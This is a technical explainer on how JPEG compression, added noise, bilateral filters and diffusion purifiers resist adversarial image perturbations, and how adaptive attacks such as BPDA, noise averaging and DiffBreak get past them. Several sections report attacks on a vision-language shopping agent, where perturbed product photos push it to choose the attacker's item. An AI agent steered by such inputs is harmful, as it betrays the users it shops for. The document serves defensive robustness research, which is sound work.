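JPEG then divides each coefficient by a step size, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores it. To display the image, software multiplies each stored number by its step size and reverses the transform. The steps are generally larger for high frequencies and for lower quality settings.

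Suppose that the step is 20 and a perturbation raises a coefficient by 1.

| Clean coefficient | Attacked coefficient | Clean, after JPEG | Attacked, after JPEG | Change after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The perturbation has an energy of 1 in both rows, and only the underlying image differs. Rounding removes all of that energy in one row and multiplies it by 400 in the other.

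Rounding is like a projection in that rounding a second time changes nothing, but it is not linear. If JPEG rounds to multiples of 20, then 9.5 and 1 each become 0, while their sum, 10.5, becomes 20. The energies of the rounded value and the rounding error also don't add up to the original energy. A coefficient of 10.5 has an energy of 110.25, but its rounded value of 20 has an energy of 400, and the error of −9.5 has an energy of 90.25.

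If clean coefficients were spread evenly between rounding thresholds 20 apart, a change of 1 would cross a threshold one time in 20 and become a change of 20. The average change would still be 1, but the average energy would rise from 1 to 20. In practice, most high-frequency coefficients of a photograph are close to zero and far from a threshold, so rounding usually removes small changes to them.

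Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, give a condition under which a change is certain to vanish. If Q is the step and r is the difference between the clean coefficient and its rounded value, rounding erases every change d with

|d| < Q/2 − |r|.

In the example, changes smaller than 2 meet this condition for the coefficient of 8, but only changes smaller than 0.5 meet it for the coefficient of 9.5. Lin and colleagues calculated the share of coefficients that met the condition in attacked images and compared it with a model's accuracy after JPEG compression. The rank correlation was only 0.19 on photographs containing text and 0.26 on pages from a web shop. The share of changes that rounding erases therefore predicts poorly whether the attack will fail, perhaps because the surviving changes can be enough to fool the model.

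Clipping is a smaller departure from the energy sum. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, so an increase of 8 is unchanged at a brightness of 100 but is cut to 5 at a brightness of 250. As with rounding, the loss depends on the image, but clipping affects only pixels near black or white and cannot increase the difference between two images.

### Hidden gradients

Rounding also disrupts the attacker's search. As a coefficient rises, its rounded value stays constant and then jumps. The slope between jumps is zero, so the chain rule gives a gradient of zero for JPEG and the classifier together, and PGD has no direction to follow. If the attacker instead leaves JPEG out of the calculation, the attack becomes oblivious. Either way, JPEG looks stronger than it is, which misled researchers about early JPEG defences.

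Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described the problem in 2018 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, along with a way around it called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real JPEG step to get the classifier's input, but calculates the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced JPEG. The simplest such function returns its input unchanged, so its slope is 1. The averages above suggest that this crude substitute can work because, across many coefficients, rounding keeps a change of 1 at 1 on average.

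Lin and colleagues cite the example of PRAC, a recent attack on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. It succeeded in 93.3 per cent of cases without a defence and in 21.6 per cent with JPEG at quality 75. When the attacker optimised the perturbation through JPEG, the success rate rose to 53.3 per cent. JPEG still helped, but about half of its apparent benefit had come from the attacker's failure to account for it.

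JPEG can also fail against small perturbations. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) put JPEG at quality 25 in front of a small CIFAR-10 network and attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. Accuracy was 12.7 per cent under a single-step attack and 0.6 per cent under a multi-step one.

### What added noise does to a perturbation

Adding random noise ε to the input removes none of the perturbation. With the same noise, the clean image becomes x + ε and the attacked image becomes x + δ + ε, so they still differ by δ. In the linear model, the output still shifts by w·δ, and the noise adds a random amount that averages to zero. Any protection has to come from the curved decision boundaries of a real network or from training the network on noisy images.

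Stalder and colleagues explain the benefit geometrically. Around each image are regions where the model gives the wrong answer, and the attacker has to move the image into one of them. Noise will probably knock the attacked image out of the region if it is a thin filament, but if the region is thick, the image stays inside and the attack succeeds.

Noise also makes each gradient unreliable, because the gradient depends on one random draw. Attackers respond by averaging the gradient over several draws, a method called expectation over transformation.

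### JPEG and noise in front of an AI agent

Lin and colleagues tested both defences on an AI agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent looked at a web-shop page with five products and had to choose the one named in the search box. The attacker could change the photograph of one of the other four products by up to 64/255 per pixel to make the agent choose that product. Changes of this size are visible, but two people who labelled the attacked photographs could still recognise the products.

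On 200 clean pages, JPEG at quality 60 lowered the agent's accuracy by 3.0 points and noise with a standard deviation of 16/255 lowered it by 3.4. The researchers attacked 60 pages. Their oblivious attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence and prepared eight perturbations per page, three of them designed to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur. The researchers scored each page on the most damaging of the eight. The adaptive attacker used BPDA to pass gradients through JPEG and averaged over two draws of noise at each step.

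| Defence | Accuracy, oblivious attacker | Accuracy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |

With JPEG, the number of pages the agent got right fell from 24 to 5. The test is too small to rank the two defences, because the 95 per cent intervals for the adaptive results overlap, at 1.7 to 16.7 per cent for JPEG and 5.0 to 20.0 per cent for noise.

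The large budget put JPEG at a disadvantage. By Parseval's identity, a perturbation that changes every pixel in a block by 64 brightness levels has a root-mean-square coefficient of 64. Rounding with a step of 20 can change the difference between two coefficients by at most 20, so most of the perturbation survives.

JPEG did better at 8/255, but the result depended on which quality settings the attacker had prepared for. On 126 photographs containing text, JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9 per cent accuracy against perturbations designed to survive compression at qualities from 60 to 95. Adding one perturbation designed for qualities down to 10 reduced accuracy to 57.1 per cent, even though the attacker still didn't know the exact setting.

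### Noise followed by bilateral filters

A defender can also add noise and then smooth it away. Stalder and colleagues do this with bilateral filters, which replace each pixel with an average of its neighbours but give little weight to neighbours of a very different colour. This weighting keeps edges sharp, but it also makes the filter nonlinear, because the weights depend on the image and on any perturbation in it.

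Their noise has a variance of 0.032 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is about 32 times the energy of a perturbation that uses the full budget of 8/255 at every pixel. The table shows results for a small CIFAR-10 network that they trained and tested with each kind of preprocessing.

| Preprocessing | Clean accuracy | Multi-step ℓ∞ attack | Attack averaging over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
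| Bilateral filters | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filters | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Filters, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% |

Under the multi-step attack, the filters alone added less than one point and noise alone about 25, but noise followed by filters added about 36. The energy that the filters remove does not easily explain this gain, since the filters did so little alone. Stalder and colleagues argue that the two steps stop different attacks. Filters pull an attacked image back towards the clean one, which works unless the wrong region comes very close to the clean image. Such a region is likely to be thin, and noise works well against thin regions.

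They also combined the preprocessor with adversarial training in a much larger network. The combination scored 90.12 per cent on clean images, 74.32 per cent under AutoAttack and 73.00 per cent under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise. An earlier network of the same size, which had no preprocessor and was trained on three times as many artificial images, scored 71.41 per cent under AutoAttack.

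The researchers also designed an attack for this defence and used it on smaller networks. The attack keeps the bilateral filters but leaves out the noise. They reason that the noise averages to zero, so filtering the image without noise gives the preprocessor's average output. That would be exact for a linear filter, but a bilateral filter changes its weights when noise changes the pixels, so the average of many filtered noisy images generally differs from the filtered noise-free image. A more accurate attack might therefore do more damage.

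The preprocessor still improved accuracy under this attack, but its especially large gains at high budgets disappeared. Stalder and colleagues suspect that hidden gradients in the bilateral filters had produced those gains. Another of their attacks, a version of PGD, averaged over only two draws of noise per step, which may be too few for a reliable gradient.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification uses an image generator to remove the adversarial perturbation. The generator is a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones in many small steps, which can also generate a new image from pure noise. To purify an input, the defender adds a moderate amount of noise and uses the model to regenerate the image from the noisy version. DiffPure (2022) is the usual point of comparison.

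The noising step is

x_t = √α (x + δ) + √(1 − α) ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 at each pixel and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. With the same noise, the clean and attacked images now differ by √α δ. If α = 0.8, the perturbation keeps 80 per cent of its energy. On the scale from −1 to 1 that these models use, a perturbation of 8/255 now has only about a sixty-fourth of the noise's energy. The noise has hidden the perturbation without removing much of it.

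Whether the perturbation disappears depends on the denoising network, which is nonlinear and so does not keep a fixed share of δ. The network can add details that were in neither the clean image nor the attacked one, and a different draw of noise gives a different result.

More noise hides the perturbation better but also destroys more of the image. In one comparison on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, raising DiffPure's noise level from 0.2 to 0.3 increased robust accuracy from 40.63 to 48.24 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. At 0.4, clean accuracy fell to 61.71 per cent and robust accuracy to 41.67 per cent.

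Lin and colleagues measured how much of the perturbation's energy remained after purification with a fast version of Divide-and-Conquer, a diffusion purifier, using four denoising steps. Low-frequency perturbations kept a median of 91 per cent of their energy in the area of the attacked photograph. The agent still chose correctly on 87.5 per cent of pages when scored on the worst of the oblivious attacker's eight perturbations. Without a defence, the five low-frequency perturbations alone had made the agent choose the attacker's product on 41 of the 60 pages. Purification had apparently made the perturbations much less harmful while leaving nearly all of their energy in place, which is hard to reconcile with the energy account.

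An adaptive attacker reduced the accuracy from 87.5 to 57.5 per cent. This is still far better than with JPEG or added noise, but it is an upper bound, since a stronger attack could reduce the accuracy further. When the researchers ran the attack for longer on 20 pages, accuracy fell by another 15 points with a simpler diffusion purifier, but by only 2.5 with Divide-and-Conquer.

### Keeping the low frequencies in FreqPure

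Purification damages the image as well as the perturbation, so a defender may want to protect the parts that the attacker has hardly changed. FreqPure, the method in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, searches for those parts in the Fourier transform. Each coefficient has an amplitude (the strength of the wave) and a phase (its position), but energy depends only on amplitude. For example, the signals (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) have the same energy at every frequency and differ only in phase.

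The FreqPure paper compared 512 ImageNet photographs with attacked versions, using several networks, attacks and perturbation budgets. It plotted how much the attacks changed the amplitude, as a percentage of the original image's amplitude, and the phase, as an angle. Both curves rose almost steadily with frequency.

The amplitude curve is a relative spectrum, so it would rise even for a perturbation with equal amplitude at every frequency. The phase curve would rise too, because a small perturbation shifts the phase of a weak wave more than that of a strong one. FreqPure only needs a guide to which parts of the input to trust, and relative damage is still a sensible one.

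At each step of the regeneration, FreqPure replaces the new image's lowest-frequency amplitudes with the input's and keeps its lowest-frequency phases within a small range of the input's. On CIFAR-10, the best results came from copying the amplitudes within a radius of 3 (25 of the 1,024 frequencies) and restricting the phases within a radius of 2 (nine frequencies).

The designers have since updated their results, which come from 512 test images per dataset. The table gives the new figures for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

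| Test | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 92.19% | 59.39% | 77.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 92.19% | 87.89% | 89.06% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | 71.88% | 59.77% | Not reported |

The frequency steps did help. On CIFAR-10, the same purifier without them had an accuracy of 71.68 per cent under AutoAttack and 91.79 per cent on clean images. Copying amplitudes raised accuracy under attack to 77.35 per cent but reduced clean accuracy to 89.07 per cent. Restricting the phases as well raised clean accuracy to 92.19 per cent without changing accuracy under attack.

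But AutoAttack combines several attacks, so it should normally do at least as much damage as PGD. A score 18 points higher under AutoAttack suggests that the attack was not working properly against this defence, so the PGD figure is the better estimate. Under PGD, FreqPure beat the other purifiers on CIFAR-10 but not the best adversarially trained network of the same size, which scored 66.01 per cent. FreqPure's designers acknowledge that accurate gradients are hard to compute for diffusion purifiers. They also did not test an attack confined to the low frequencies, where FreqPure copies the attacker's amplitudes back into the image at every step.

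### DiffBreak and its re-test

Gradients through a purifier are hard to compute because it may run its network many times in a row, and storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory. Researchers therefore often used approximations. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in earlier attempts to compute the exact gradient and built software that corrects them. They also criticised purifying each attacked image only once, since an attacker may be able to resubmit the same image until one attempt succeeds.

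MimicDiffusion is a purifier that generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 92.67 per cent on CIFAR-10. Computing the gradient through the guide requires second derivatives, which standard software switches off by default. With the correct gradient, Kassis and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 25.78 per cent when the defender took a majority vote over 128 purified copies, and to 2.73 per cent when a single wrong copy counted as a success for the attacker.

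DiffPure was more robust under a majority vote, keeping 39.45 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten copies against an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Kassis and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which masks the sharp changes from pixel to pixel that ordinary attacks produce. They therefore designed an attack that makes smoother changes, as attackers had done against linear filters. It passes the image through a chain of smoothing filters with different weights at every pixel, and optimises those weights to fool the purifier and classifier together.

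On 256 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this attack reduced accuracy to between 0 and 3.13 per cent for DiffPure and a guided variant of it, each with five classifiers and a majority vote. The attack keeps the perceptual distance, which compares two images through the internal features of a neural network, within 0.05. It has no ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit, so the perturbations may have had more energy than those in the earlier tests, and we can't tell how much of the extra damage came from their low frequencies and how much from their size.

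Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, repeated the low-frequency attack on 64 CIFAR-10 images, with three trials.

| Defence | Accuracy under the low-frequency attack |
|---|---|
| Denoising in one step | 0.0% |
| DiffPure | 0.0% |
| AAOpt | 85.41% |
| TARO combined with AAOpt | 90.10% |

TARO starts from the input and adjusts the pixels a little at a time, rather than regenerating the image from a noisy copy. It moves them towards a target built from denoised versions at different noise levels. The high-noise version supplies the overall structure and the low-noise version supplies the detail. AAOpt, an earlier method from the same researchers, also adjusts the input gradually, and uses a second model that has learned what adversarial perturbations typically look like.

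The re-test confirms that the attack defeats standard purifiers, but it is weaker evidence for TARO. The sample was small, and the designers tested their own defence, only in combination with AAOpt. TARO alone may be less robust. In a separate test on 128 images, using AutoAttack with gradients taken through the whole optimisation, it scored 71.09 per cent, compared with 87.50 per cent for the combination. Wesego and Rooshenas also found that TARO alone was much weaker against ℓ2 attacks, and suggest that smoother, more widely spread perturbations are harder for it to correct.

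### One perturbation against many defences

An adaptive attacker may not need to know exactly which defence is in place. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations through one diffusion purifier and tried them unchanged on eight other defences, including an averaging filter, JPEG and DiffPure. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the perturbations succeeded 80.4 per cent of the time on average.

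All the defences used the same classifier, which made the attack easier. But this was not enough by itself, since perturbations computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong diffusion purifiers. An averaging filter is linear, JPEG rounds values and a diffusion model regenerates the image, so no single energy calculation covers all three. Each must still preserve the features the classifier needs to recognise the image, so an attacker who changes those features can defeat all three.
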